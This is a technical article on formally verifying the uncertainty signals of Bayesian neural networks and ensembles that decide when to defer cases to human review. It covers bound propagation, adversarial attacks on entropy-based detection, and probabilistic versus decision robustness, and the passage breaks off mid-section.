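# Formal verification of uncertainty estimates from Bayesian neural networks and ensembles

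## Uncertainty signals, deferral rules and neural network verification

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers, called weights, that turns an input such as an image into an output such as a probability for each possible label. Systems that hand hard cases to a person also need an uncertainty signal, a number that indicates how far to trust the label. Formal verification of uncertainty estimates means proving that this signal stays on one side of a chosen value for every input in some set, including any that an attacker picked to mislead the network. The subject draws on Bayesian and ensemble methods, which produce the signals, and on neural network verification, which is used to prove claims about a network's outputs.

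### Deferral by threshold

*On the Benefits of Uncertainty Estimation for Species Classification* (2026) describes a typical case, in which a network identifies diatoms (microscopic algae) for routine environmental monitoring. If the network's confidence clears a threshold, the specimen is labelled automatically; otherwise it goes to a taxonomist. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) sets out the general form, a system with a predictor $f$, a confidence score $\kappa$ and a threshold $\tau$ that answers $f(x)$ when $\kappa(x) \geq \tau$ and abstains otherwise. Coverage is the share of inputs the system answers, and selective risk is its average loss on those inputs. Raising the threshold lowers both. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) traces the idea to Chow's rejection rule. A later extension,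 learning to defer, trains the predictor jointly with a component that decides when to reject, taking into account the expert's accuracy and the cost of review.

A deferral rule can send many correct predictions to human review. *RobustDefect-LLM* (2026) classified industrial surface defects and required a confidence of at least 0.90 to act without a person. The rule sent 237 of 270 test images to review. The network had mislabelled only two of the 270, and review caught both. All 33 automatic decisions were correct, but with so few cases the 95% confidence interval for their accuracy runs from 89.43% to 100%. Both errors were among the 14 images with confidence under 0.60, so on this test set a threshold of 0.60 would also have caught them while sending only 14 images to review.

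A test of this kind measures the signal on 270 images but does not establish how it will behave on a new image, especially one that someone has altered slightly to raise the confidence. A defect mislabelled with a confidence of 0.95 would skip review. More test images would narrow the confidence interval but would not solve this problem, because an attacker does not draw inputs at random from the test distribution. Ruling the problem out requires a guarantee that covers all the altered images at once.

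### Bayesian neural networks and their approximations

An ordinary network computes in layers. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products and a constant, and passes the sum through an activation function. A common choice is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. In classification, a final softmax step turns the outputs into probabilities that sum to one. Training searches for a single weight vector $w$ that fits the data $\mathcal{D}$.

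A Bayesian neural network (BNN) has a probability distribution over weight vectors instead. The designer chooses a prior $p(w)$, and Bayes' rule combines it with the data to give the posterior:

$$p(w \mid \mathcal{D}) = \frac{p(\mathcal{D} \mid w)\,p(w)}{p(\mathcal{D})}$$

The averaged prediction weighs every possible network by its posterior density:

$$p(y \mid x, \mathcal{D}) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\,p(w \mid \mathcal{D})\,dw$$

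Weight vectors with high posterior probability tend to give similar outputs near the training data. Further away, their outputs can diverge, which can warn that a prediction may be unreliable. Nobody can evaluate these expressions exactly for a network of useful size, because $p(\mathcal{D})$ and the average are both integrals over thousands or millions of dimensions. In practice, "the posterior" of a BNN therefore means an approximation of the true posterior.

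Variational inference fits a simpler distribution $q(w)$ to the posterior by optimisation. Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues (2015) introduced a widely used version, Bayes by Backprop, in *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks*. Usually $q$ is a Gaussian that treats the weights as independent, each with its own mean and variance. Training adjusts the means and variances to minimise the Kullback–Leibler divergence from $q$ to the posterior, which measures the mismatch between the two distributions. The Gaussian form is convenient for proofs because the probability that one weight lies in a given interval has a standard formula and, since the weights are independent under $q$, the probabilities for several weights multiply.

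Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) explain in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* that the posterior of a large network has many separate peaks, and common variational methods settle around one. These methods therefore understate how much plausible networks disagree. If a verifier works on an approximation $q$ produced this way, its proofs are correct for $q$, but $q$ is narrower than the true posterior.

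Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) makes no assumption about the posterior's shape. It treats the weight vector as a particle sliding over a landscape defined by the posterior density, simulates the motion in many small steps, and records a sample at the end of each run. It needs only the product $p(\mathcal{D} \mid w)\,p(w)$ and its gradient, so it avoids computing the intractable $p(\mathcal{D})$. The distribution of the samples approaches the true posterior as the simulation grows longer. Given $S$ samples $w_1, \dots, w_S$, the mean prediction of the $S$ corresponding networks approximates the integral for the averaged prediction.

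Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, ran HMC on modern architectures to find out what is lost by using methods that need less computation. They used 512 specialised processors, and a single sample could take tens of thousands of passes through the training data. The less demanding methods gave predictive distributions that differed from HMC's. The HMC networks were good at detecting out-of-distribution inputs, which are of a kind absent from the training data. But they were surprisingly inaccurate when the test data shifted, so approximating the posterior closely does not guarantee good predictions.

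Sampling has since become much faster. Sommer and Rügamer (2026), in *Position*, report that newer samplers take about as long as ordinary training once each run has a good starting point, whereas older ones took 10 or 100 times as long. Their examples include an image classifier with 73 million weights.

### Deep ensembles

Deep ensembles are the standard alternative to computing a posterior. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) train $M$ networks separately on the full dataset, each with its own random initial weights and data order, and average their predicted probabilities. They recommend $M = 5$ as a default. They found that random initialization and shuffling were enough to make the networks usefully different, and that training each network on a different resampling of the data made the results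 worse.

Researchers disagree about whether an ensemble counts as Bayesian. Sommer and Rügamer accept it as a valid approximation to the posterior only in special cases, but Izmailov and colleagues found that ensemble predictions were closer to HMC's than those of standard variational inference were. The dispute hardly matters for verification, because a trained ensemble and a stored set of HMC samples are both finite lists of weight vectors whose predictions are averaged equally.

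How much the extra networks improve the signal depends on the task. In *probly*, Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) compared many methods on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. A single network was highly competitive at rejecting images that the classifier would probably get wrong, but deep ensembles clearly beat it at spotting images very unlike the training set. This evidence supports using several networks mostly for detecting strange inputs, and much less for rejecting ordinary hard ones.

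### Three uncertainty signals

Write $p_c(x, w)$ for the probability that the network with weights $w$ gives to class $c$, and $\bar p_c(x)$ for its average over the posterior or over the ensemble. The simplest signal is the top averaged class probability,

$$\max_c \bar p_c(x),$$

and the system defers when this falls below the deferral threshold. For a single network, *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) describes the same quantity as the traditional baseline for selective prediction. Entropy uses the whole list of averaged probabilities:

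$$H(x) = -\sum_c \bar p_c(x) \log \bar p_c(x)$$

It is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when all classes are equally likely, so here the system defers above the threshold. Predictive variance measures how widely the networks spread around their average. For a numerical output $f(x, w)$ and $M$ networks with mean output $\bar f(x)$, it is

$$V(x) = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \bigl(f(x, w_m) - \bar f(x)\bigr)^2,$$

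and high values again trigger deferral. For a BNN the sum becomes an average over the posterior.

Top probability and entropy depend only on the networks' average prediction, which can hide disagreement. Suppose two ensembles each have four networks and two classes. In the first, all four networks give class A a probability of 0.5. In the second, two networks give it 1 and two give it 0. Both ensembles have a top averaged probability of 0.5 and an entropy of $\log 2$, or about 0.69. But the variance of the class A probability is 0 in the first ensemble and 0.25 in the second.

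### Noise in the data and lack of data

The unanimous ensemble and the divided one are uncertain for different reasons. The unanimous networks may all have learned that inputs of this kind carry label A half the time. This is aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the data and would remain even with more examples. The divided networks have not learned which label is right. This is epistemic uncertainty, which more examples could resolve.

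Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017), in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, separate the two with the law of total variance. Let the network with weights $w$ predict a mean $\mu_w(x)$ and a noise variance $\sigma_w^2(x)$. Then

$$\operatorname{Var}[y \mid x] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_w\bigl[\sigma_w^2(x)\bigr]}_{\text{noise in the data}} + \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}_w\bigl[\mu_w(x)\bigr]}_{\text{differences between weights}}$$

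For fixed weights, the average of $y^2$ is $\sigma_w^2 + \mu_w^2$. Averaging over $w$ and subtracting the square of the overall mean leaves the average noise variance plus the variance of the means. The predictive variance $V(x)$ above, applied to the networks' means, is only the second term, which comes from variation in the weights.

For a yes/no label, the noise variance is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of "yes". *Improving predictions of Bayesian neural nets via local linearization* (2020) splits the total variance for this case into noise and variance from the weights. If all four networks in an ensemble predict $p = 0.5$, the total variance is 0.25, and all of it is noise. If two predict $p = 0$ and two predict $p = 1$, the total is still 0.25, but all of it comes from the weights.

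Entropy can be split in a similar way. Subtracting the average entropy of the individual networks from the entropy of the averaged prediction gives the epistemic part, which is the mutual information between label and weights. Depeweg and colleagues tested this on an artificial curve with 750 data points, dense in three places and sparse between them, and with noise that varied along the curve. The epistemic part rose where data were scarce. Total uncertainty did not identify those places because the noise dominated it. A deferral rule meant to catch unfamiliar inputs can fail in the same way if it thresholds total uncertainty.

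When the noise level is constant, it matters less whether the threshold is set on total uncertainty or on the part that comes from the weights. As *Functional Distribution Networks (FDN)* (2025) observes, all variation in the total from one input to another then comes from the weights, so a threshold on the total is equivalent to a shifted threshold on the weight term. Gillis and Trappenberg caution that the split between noise and ignorance depends on the modeller's choices. The same variability can count as noise under one set of input features and as ignorance under a richer one.

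### Proving a claim about every input

Verifying a network means proving that for every input in a set $X$, called the input region, the output has property $P$. Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023) give the standard example, local robustness, in *When to Trust AI*. The region contains every input within a distance $\epsilon$ of a given one, and the property is that the predicted class stays correct. For images, one common distance lets every pixel change by up to $\epsilon$ independently. Statements about an uncertainty signal have the same form, with the signal and its threshold in place of the class.

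Testing cannot establish that a property holds for every input in a region. An image with 784 pixels has $2^{784}$ variants, or about $10^{236}$, even if each pixel may only move up or down by exactly $\epsilon$. If a test on 10,000 random points of the region finds no failures, we can conclude with 95% confidence that failures fill less than about 0.03% of it. An attacker needs only one failure and can search for it using the network's gradient, which shows which small changes move the output most. Kwiatkowska and Zhang show a dashboard photograph in which turning a single pixel green changed the classification of a traffic light from red to green. A failed attack does not prove that the property holds either, because a better attack may exist.

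A verification method is sound if the property holds whenever the method reports that it does. It is complete if it always reaches a verdict and its negative verdicts are also correct. Complete methods encode the network exactly as constraints for a solver, whose running time can grow exponentially with the size of the network. For ReLU networks, finding the smallest input change that alters the classification is NP-complete. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng et al., 2018) notes that Reluplex, an early complete solver, could need several hours for one input to a network of 300 neurons. The paper's own method, CROWN, is sound but incomplete, and it handled a network of over 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core. CROWN is faster because it computes bounds on the outputs instead of their exact range. A sound bound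 is never wrong, but it may be too loose to decide the question, or even vacuous, such as a proof that a probability lies between 0 and 1. Branch-and-bound methods are a compromise between the two approaches. They split a problem into smaller ones and apply bounds that are quick to compute to each piece.

### Interval bound propagation

The sound method that needs the least computation replaces each number in the network with an interval and propagates the intervals forward layer by layer. It sums intervals by adding their lower ends together and their upper ends together, and it applies ReLU to each end separately.

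A small network from Kwiatkowska and Zhang shows why bounds can be loose. Two inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ each lie in $[-1, 1]$, and the first layer computes $z_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2)$ and $z_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$. Both ReLU inputs lie in $[-2, 2]$, so both neurons lie in $[0, 2]$. For a next-layer neuron that receives $z_1 + 3z_2$, interval arithmetic gives the range $[0, 8]$. The true maximum is 6. No input reaches 8, because $z_1 = 2$ requires $x_2 = 1$ and $z_2 = 2$ requires $x_2 = -1$. Interval arithmetic does not account for the inputs that the two neurons share. CROWN and related methods keep part of that information by bounding each neuron with linear functions of the inputs, which here gives an upper bound of 7. Linear bounds can therefore prove that the sum never exceeds 7.5, while interval arithmetic cannot. Neither method can prove a limit of 6.5, although the sum never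 exceeds it.

In a BNN the weights vary as well as the inputs, and interval arithmetic covers this with one more rule. The product of two intervals runs from the smallest to the largest of the four products of their end points. Take a neuron with one input $x$ in $[1, 2]$, one weight $w$ in $[-1, 3]$ and no added constant:

| | $w = -1$ | $w = 3$ |
|---|---|---|
| $x = 1$ | −1 | 3 |
| $x = 2$ | −2 | 6 |

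The product lies in $[-2, 6]$, so the ReLU output lies in $[0, 6]$. This one calculation covers every combination of an input in the region and a weight in the interval.

A Gaussian weight, however, can fall outside any finite interval. If $w$ has mean 1 and standard deviation 1, it falls in $[-1, 3]$ with probability about 95.4%. The calculation therefore proves that, with probability at least 95.4%, a network drawn from this posterior has outputs between 0 and 6 on the whole input region. It does not bound the output for the remaining 4.6% of draws, so it does not yet bound the average output over all draws.

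## What it means to verify an uncertainty estimate

Experiments have shown that an attacker can usually defeat a defense that relies on a Bayesian network's uncertainty to detect misleading inputs. The defense seemed plausible because an image altered to fool a network usually lies slightly outside the training data, where networks drawn from the posterior should give different predictions. The system would then detect high entropy or variance and send the image to a person.

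### Attacks on the uncertainty signal

*Attacking Bayes* (Feng, Rudner and colleagues, 2024) tested BNNs on three tasks. The first was classification using the averaged prediction. The second was to detect altered images by their high entropy, after the attacker had changed half of the test images so that the BNN mislabelled them. The third was to detect images from a different dataset, such as pictures of clothing shown to a network trained on digits. These made up half of the test images, and the attacker altered them to lower their entropy. The attacker knew the whole network and could draw samples from its posterior.

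The study covered HMC, variational inference with independent Gaussian weights, Monte Carlo dropout, and function-space variational inference. Monte Carlo dropout switches off random neurons at prediction time and treats each resulting network as a sample from the posterior. Function-space variational inference fits the approximation using the functions the networks compute as well as their weights.

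For the two detection tasks, the score was average selective accuracy. The system rejects the most uncertain $r$ per cent of the images, and the experimenters plot its accuracy on the rest against $r$. The score is the area under this curve, scaled so that perfect accuracy at every $r$ gives 100%. Suppose that the system labels half of the images correctly and the other half wrongly. A signal that ranks every wrong image as more uncertain than every correct one then scores $\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\ln 2$, or about 84.7%. A random ranking scores 50%, and a completely reversed ranking scores $\tfrac{1}{2} - \tfrac{1}{2}\ln 2$, or about 15.3%. (Feng and colleagues give 87.5% and 12.5% for the extremes because they approximate a curve by a straight line.)

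These are the results in per cent for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, where the attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Method | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, attacked | Detecting altered digits | Detecting clothing, no attack | Detecting clothing, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 99.3 | 0.6 | 60.2 | 83.9 | 47.2 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 99.4 | 0.5 | 27.3 | 83.9 | 20.0 |
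| Variational inference | 99.2 | 0.6 | 20.3 | 83.9 | 18.0 |
| Function-space variational inference | 99.3 | 0.6 | 17.5 | 84.1 | 15.5 |

An ordinary network with the same architecture kept 1.1% accuracy under attack, so the posterior gave the labels no protection. HMC was better than the other methods at detection. It scored 60.2% on altered digits, which is above the random level, but only 41.3% on the clothing dataset FashionMNIST. HMC was practical only for a network with about 100,000 parameters, so these results don't show how larger HMC networks would do. On small colour photographs, where pixels could change by at most 8/255, the three other methods scored between 15.2% and 15.3% on the third task, which means the altered foreign images usually looked more certain than the genuine ones.

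When random noise on the same scale as the attack was added to half of the digits, the HMC network's selective accuracy fell only from 99.98% to 99.95%. A developer who tested the signal with random disturbances would therefore have judged it very reliable. An attacker also does not need to target the entropy. Attacks designed only to change the label lowered the dropout network's score for altered digits to 24.6%, because pushing an image deep into the wrong class makes the network confident in the wrong label.

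Attackers can also raise uncertainty. Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, moved the entropy of a BNN in both directions. They used variational inference to train a small network, with two hidden layers of ten neurons, to recognize digits. Pictures of the letters A to J served as out-of-distribution inputs. Before the attack, entropy was low for digits and high for letters. Changes with a total Euclidean length of 0.5, or about 0.018 per pixel when spread evenly over the 784 pixels, raised the entropy of the digits until it was nearly useless for telling them from letters. Lowering the entropy of the letters was harder, but changes of the same size nearly closed the gap between letters and digits. In a separate test on wine data, which targeted the predicted value of the wine, attackers who had the training data but did not know the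 network's architecture did almost as well as attackers with full knowledge.

### The dispute over inherent robustness

Feng and colleagues were responding to several papers that had called BNNs inherently robust. By their account, Smith and Gal reported in 2018 that epistemic uncertainty helps to detect altered images. Carbone and colleagues (2020) and Bortolussi and colleagues (2022) argued from theory that with unlimited data, the loss gradients of the different networks in the posterior cancel out on average, which removes the gradient that most attacks follow. Their experiments seemed to confirm this, with an HMC network classifying 97% of attacked digits correctly and a variational one 93.8%.

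Feng and colleagues examined the published code and found errors that had weakened the attacks. For example, the code applied the softmax function twice, which flattens the probabilities and makes the gradient less informative. After they corrected the errors, accuracy under attack was 2.2% for HMC and 0.07% for variational inference. In the corrected test, Smith and Gal's detector did no better than chance. Feng and colleagues dispute that the theorem about unlimited data explains how trained networks behave, but not the theorem itself.

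The evidence still supports a weaker claim, that a better approximation of the posterior gives some extra robustness. *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wicker, Patane and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier evidence for this claim and, in experiments on aircraft collision avoidance, proves higher lower bounds for HMC networks than for variational ones. Three of these researchers also worked on the 2020 theorem. The HMC detection scores above also support the claim. But a signal that scores 47% on unfamiliar images under attack is too unreliable to decide when to defer, since random guessing scores 50%.

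Later papers still report robustness, with evidence of varying strength. *Bayesian Low-Rank LeArning (Bella)* (2024) reports that its method resists attack better than an ordinary network does, but the test used a single-step attack. This is weak evidence, because Feng and colleagues' function-space network labelled 42% of digits correctly under a single-step attack and 0.6% under a repeated one. *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025) trains BNNs on altered inputs and tests them more severely, including with an attack on entropy and Feng and colleagues' attack on both label and entropy. Such training may make attacks harder to find, but it doesn't prove anything about a whole input region.

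### Always deferring and never deferring

An attacker who lowers the uncertainty signal gets a bad case past the reviewer. One who raises it floods the reviewer with cases the system could have handled. Preventing each requires its own guarantee. Let $u(x)$ be the signal, oriented so that high values mean more uncertainty, and let the system defer when $u(x) > \tau$. For the top averaged class probability, we can take $u(x) = 1 - \max_c \bar p_c(x)$. On an input region $X$, the two properties are:

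$$\text{always defers:}\quad \forall x \in X,\; u(x) > \tau$$

$$\text{never defers:}\quad \forall x \in X,\; u(x) \leq \tau$$

The properties cannot both hold, but both fail if a region contains some inputs that trigger deferral and some that do not.

A verifier that knew the smallest and largest values of $u$ on the region could always say which case applies. In practice it has only sound bounds $L$ and $U$, with $L \leq u(x) \leq U$ for every $x$ in $X$. That leads to three possible outcomes:

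| Bounds | Outcome |
|---|---|
| $L > \tau$ | Certified to defer |
| $U \leq \tau$ | Certified to proceed |
| $L \leq \tau < U$ | Undecided |

Wicker and colleagues illustrate both kinds of certificate with a BNN that distinguishes speed limit signs from warning signs. Each region contains every image whose pixels all differ from the original's by at most 2/255. Around a photograph of a 50 km/h sign, they prove that the averaged probability of "speed limit" never falls below 0.81. Around a nonsense sign that belongs to neither class, they prove that neither class's averaged probability reaches 0.75. If a system defers when the top probability is below 0.75, so that $\tau = 0.25$, it is certified to proceed throughout the first region, where $u$ is at most 0.19, and to defer throughout the second, where $u$ is above 0.25.

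A region can be undecided because the bounds are too loose or because the region is mixed. Suppose again that $\tau = 0.25$ and the verifier finds only that $u$ lies between 0 and 0.4. If the true range is 0.05 to 0.2, the system never defers in this region, and tighter bounds would prove it. If the true range is 0.05 to 0.35, the region is mixed and tighter bounds would not resolve it, but an attack can prove that it is mixed by finding one input on each side of the threshold. Splitting the region into smaller pieces can help in both cases, because some pieces may lie entirely on one side.

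When a system requires a top probability above 0.5 to proceed, as most would, certification to proceed also guarantees that the label is the same, though not necessarily correct, throughout a connected region, such as the set of all images within $\epsilon$ of a given one. The averaged probabilities change continuously with the input, so if two images in the region had different labels, the two leading classes would tie somewhere on any path between them in the region. Neither class can exceed 0.5 at a tie, so the system would defer there, which contradicts the certificate.

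### Probabilistic robustness and decision robustness

In a BNN there are two things one might verify: the individual networks that the posterior describes, or the single prediction that comes from averaging them. Wicker and colleagues define a property for each. Let $S$ be a set of acceptable outputs and $f(x, w)$ the output of the network with weights $w$. Probabilistic robustness is the probability that a network drawn from the posterior gives acceptable outputs on the whole region:

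$$P_{\text{safe}}(X, S) = \Pr_{w \sim p(w \mid \mathcal{D})}\bigl(\forall x \in X,\; f(x, w) \in S\bigr)$$

Decision robustness concerns the decision $\hat y(x)$ that the system makes from the averaged prediction, and requires that

$$\forall x \in X,\; \hat y(x) \in S.$$

For classification, $\hat y(x)$ is normally the class with the highest averaged probability. For a numerical output, it is the mean output. Probabilistic robustness is a number between 0 and 1, while decision robustness either holds or does not. The deferral properties are of the same kind as decision robustness, because the system compares the threshold with a single signal that combines all the networks.

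Bounds on probabilistic robustness also lead to three outcomes, once someone sets thresholds for safe and unsafe. Wicker and colleagues divided the inputs of an aircraft collision avoidance system into 1.8 million regions. They called a region safe if they could prove that more than 98% of the networks gave the correct advice throughout it, and unsafe if they could prove that fewer than 5% did. About 74% of the regions were safe, 21% unsafe and 6% neither. A region where exactly half of the networks are correct would stay in the last group no matter how tight the bounds were.

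The position of "for all $x$" in the definition matters. Probabilistic robustness first draws a network and then requires that same network to pass at every input. One could instead fix an input and ask what share of the networks pass there. The first number is never larger than the second:

$$P_{\text{safe}}(X, S) \leq \min_{x \in X} \Pr_{w}\bigl(f(x, w) \in S\bigr)$$

This holds because any network that passes everywhere also passes at the worst input. The gap can be very large. Suppose ten equally weighted networks each give the correct class a probability of 0.99 across the region, except in one small area where the network gives it 0, and these areas do not overlap. Every network fails somewhere, so the probabilistic robustness of "gives the correct class at least 0.9" is zero. Yet at every input at least nine of the ten networks give the correct class 0.99, so the averaged probability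 never falls below 0.891. A system that defers when this average is below 0.75 would correctly proceed on the whole region.

In the other direction, high probabilistic robustness does limit the averaged prediction. Let $S_{c,t}$ be the outputs that give class $c$ a probability of at least $t$. Networks that satisfy this throughout the region contribute at least $t$ to the average, and the others contribute at least zero, so

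$$\bar p_c(x) \geq t \cdot P_{\text{safe}}(X, S_{c,t}) \quad \text{for all } x \in X.$$

If 98% of the networks give class $c$ a probability of at least 0.9 everywhere, its averaged probability is at least 0.882 everywhere. The threshold $t$ is essential, because the average can favor another class even when nearly all the networks rank $c$ first. Suppose there are two classes and a hundred networks, of which 99 give $c$ a probability of 0.501 and one gives it 0. Then 99% of the networks predict $c$, which would pass the 98% test from the aircraft study, but the averaged probability of $c$ is 0.496, so the system picks the other class.

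Some studies estimate probabilistic robustness by attacking sampled networks instead of proving bounds. *Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) did this for a breast cancer classifier with 100 posterior samples and a single-step attack. The share of safe outcomes varied with the prior and was lowest for a Gaussian prior. Such estimates tend to be too high because the attack can miss failures.

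### Confident networks that disagree

It may seem that one could verify an uncertainty signal by checking the networks one at a time. A small example shows why this fails. Two equally weighted networks each give 0.99 to a different class:

| | Class 1 | Class 2 | Top probability | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.056 |
| Network B | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.056 |
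| Average | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.693 |

A system that defers when the top probability is below 0.75 will defer here, even though neither network is uncertain by itself. The probabilistic robustness is 0 if $S$ contains the outputs with a top probability below 0.75, and 1 if $S$ contains those with a top probability of at least 0.75. From either value, a reader might wrongly conclude that the system never defers. Both values are correct for the individual networks, but neither describes the signal, which is high only because the networks disagree.

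The error runs in one direction. At any input, the top probability of the average cannot exceed the average of the top probabilities:

$$\max_c \bar p_c(x) \leq \mathbb{E}_w\bigl[\max_c p_c(x, w)\bigr]$$

If every network has a top probability below 0.75, the average must too, and the system defers. Checking the networks individually can therefore prove that a system always defers, but it misses every case where the uncertainty comes from disagreement between networks, which is the reason to use several. The same check can also wrongly certify that a system proceeds, as in the example, unless it requires all the networks to be confident in the same class.

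Bounding the averaged probabilities avoids the problem. Suppose a verifier proves that, throughout a region, network A gives class 1 a probability between 0.95 and 1 and network B gives it a probability between 0 and 0.05. The averaged probabilities of classes 1 and 2 then both lie between 0.475 and 0.525, so the ensemble is certified to defer throughout the region. For a BNN with infinitely many possible weight vectors, the verifier has to bound the outputs for whole sets of weights and combine the bounds according to the sets' probabilities.

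### Can low robustness reveal a lack of data?

In an appendix, Wicker and colleagues propose certifying epistemic uncertainty separately from noise in the data by proving that probabilistic robustness is low for every class. They reason that if no class is predicted by most of the networks, the BNN must be uncertain. Their experiments on unfamiliar images instead bound the averaged probabilities.

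The proposal is sensible for a single input, where the probabilistic robustness of "predicts class $c$" is the share of networks that vote for $c$. If no class has more than 60% of the votes, at least 40% of the networks disagree with the most popular label. In the example above, each class has 50%, so the proposal detects the disagreement that a check of top probabilities missed. However, vote shares don't show how far apart the networks' probabilities are. If half of the networks give class 1 a probability of 0.51 and half give it 0.49, the vote splits evenly even though the probabilities are nearly the same. Measuring the size of the disagreement requires a different signal, such as predictive variance.

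The more serious trouble begins when the region contains more than one input. For class $c$, the relevant quantity becomes

$$R_c(X) = \Pr_w\bigl(\forall x \in X,\; \text{the network predicts } c \text{ at } x\bigr).$$

A network whose class boundary crosses the region does not predict the same class throughout the region, so it counts towards none of the $R_c$.

Consider a single network with one input $x$ between $-1$ and $1$, which gives class 1 the probability $1/(1 + e^{-10x})$. It predicts class 2 for negative inputs and class 1 for positive ones, so $R_1$ and $R_2$ are both zero. The proposed test therefore rates its uncertainty from lack of data as the highest possible. But with only one network, predictions cannot vary between networks, so the predictive variance is zero at every input. The network also has little uncertainty in the ordinary sense over most of the region. Its top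 probability is below 0.75 only when $x$ is within about 0.11 of zero, so a system with that threshold would proceed on 89% of the region. The same would happen with a BNN trained on so much data that all its networks had nearly the same boundary.

The cause is again the order of the quantifiers. If the networks disagreed throughout the region, every class would have a low vote share at every input. By the inequality for probabilistic robustness, $R_c(X)$ is at most the lowest vote share of $c$ in the region, so showing that $R_c(X)$ is small does not limit the highest vote share, which is the one that matters. A guarantee about every input should get harder to prove as the region grows, but enlarging the region can only lower $R_c(X)$, which makes the proposed test easier to pass. Wicker and colleagues' method for proving that probabilistic robustness is low likewise looks, for each set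 of weights, for just one input at which all the networks in the set give an unacceptable output.

It is possible to repair the test by reversing what it asks of each network. Instead of showing that few networks predict $c$ everywhere, the verifier shows that many networks predict $c$ nowhere. For any input $x$ in the region,

$$\Pr_w(\text{predicts } c \text{ at } x) \leq 1 - \Pr_w\bigl(\forall x' \in X,\; \text{does not predict } c \text{ at } x'\bigr).$$

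If at least 40% of the networks never predict class $c$ in the region, then $c$ gets at most 60% of the votes at every input. Proving this for every class guarantees that the networks disagree everywhere in the region. The network with the boundary at zero correctly fails the repaired test because it predicts each class somewhere in the region. Networks A and B together pass on any region where each network's prediction stays the same, since half of the networks never predict class 1 and the other half never predict class 2.

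## Dividing the weight space into boxes

*Probabilistic Safety for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues, 2020) checks the infinitely many networks of a Gaussian posterior in groups. Each group is a weight box, a set of weight vectors in which every weight lies in its own interval. One run of bound propagation covers every network in the box and every input in the region. The box's mass is the probability, under the posterior, that a network falls in the box. The 2020 method gave only lower bounds on probabilistic robustness. Wicker and colleagues added upper bounds and decision robustness in a 2023 preprint, and published a revised version with new experiments in 2024.

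### From sampled networks to a bound

The user chooses a number of samples $N$ and a weight margin $\gamma$, which sets the width of the boxes. The method then has five steps:

1. Draw a weight vector $w_i$ from the posterior.
2. Build a box around it by letting each weight $j$ move up or down by $\gamma\sigma_j$, where $\sigma_j$ is that weight's posterior standard deviation.
3. Propagate the input region and the box through the network together to get a range for the outputs.
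4. Keep the box as safe if the whole range lies in the acceptable set $S$, and otherwise discard it.
5. After $N$ draws, add up the masses of the safe boxes.

(The printed algorithms multiply $\gamma$ by the variance, but the 2023 experiments state their margins in standard deviations.)

If the weights are independent Gaussians with means $\mu_j$, the mass of a box $B$ with intervals $[l_j, u_j]$ is a product with one factor per weight:

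$$P(B) = \prod_{j} \frac{1}{2}\left[\operatorname{erf}\left(\frac{u_j - \mu_j}{\sigma_j\sqrt{2}}\right) - \operatorname{erf}\left(\frac{l_j - \mu_j}{\sigma_j\sqrt{2}}\right)\right]$$

Here erf is the error function, which gives Gaussian probabilities. For safe boxes $H_i$ and unsafe boxes $K_i$ that do not overlap,

$$\sum_i P(H_i) \;\leq\; P_{\text{safe}}(X, S) \;\leq\; 1 - \sum_i P(K_i).$$

The lower bound counts every network outside the safe boxes as a failure. It is therefore sound for any choice of boxes, and a poor choice only makes it loose. To show that a box is unsafe, the verifier attacks the sampled network to find one bad input, then propagates the whole box at that input to bound the outputs of all its networks. If no output in the resulting range is acceptable, every network in the box fails.

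Boxes around random samples can overlap, and counting the shared weights twice would make the lower bound too high. Two boxes with a mass of 0.3 each and an overlap of mass 0.1 cover only 0.5. The intersection of two boxes is also a box, so the same formula gives its mass. With many boxes, subtracting the masses of all the pairwise intersections from the sum still gives a valid lower bound.

### Bound propagation with uncertain weights

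Interval propagation needs only the product rule from the earlier one-weight example, applied at every connection. Linear bounds need an extra step, because a weight times a neuron's value is not a linear function when both can vary. If $w$ lies in $[w^L, w^U]$ and $z$ is at least $z^L$, then $(w - w^L)(z - z^L)$ and $(w^U - w)(z - z^L)$ cannot be negative. Multiplying these out gives linear bounds on the product, known as McCormick's inequalities:

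$$w^L z + w z^L - w^L z^L \;\leq\; wz \;\leq\; w^U z + w z^L - w^U z^L$$

Suppose that two neurons multiply the same input $x$, which lies in $[1, 2]$, by weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ in $[1, 1.2]$, and that the next layer takes the difference. Interval arithmetic puts both products in $[1, 2.4]$ and so the difference in $[-1.4, 1.4]$. The linear bounds are $w_1 x \leq 1.2x + w_1 - 1.2$ and $w_2 x \geq x + w_2 - 1$. Subtracting one from the other gives

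$$w_1 x - w_2 x \leq 0.2x + w_1 - w_2 - 0.2 \leq 0.4,$$

which is the true maximum.

### Bounding the averaged prediction

For decision robustness the verifier does not discard any boxes, because every network contributes to the average. In each box $J_i$, propagation gives a lowest score $y_c^L$ and a highest score $y_c^U$ for each class $c$ before the softmax. The lowest possible probability of class $c$ combines its own lowest score with the highest scores of its rivals:

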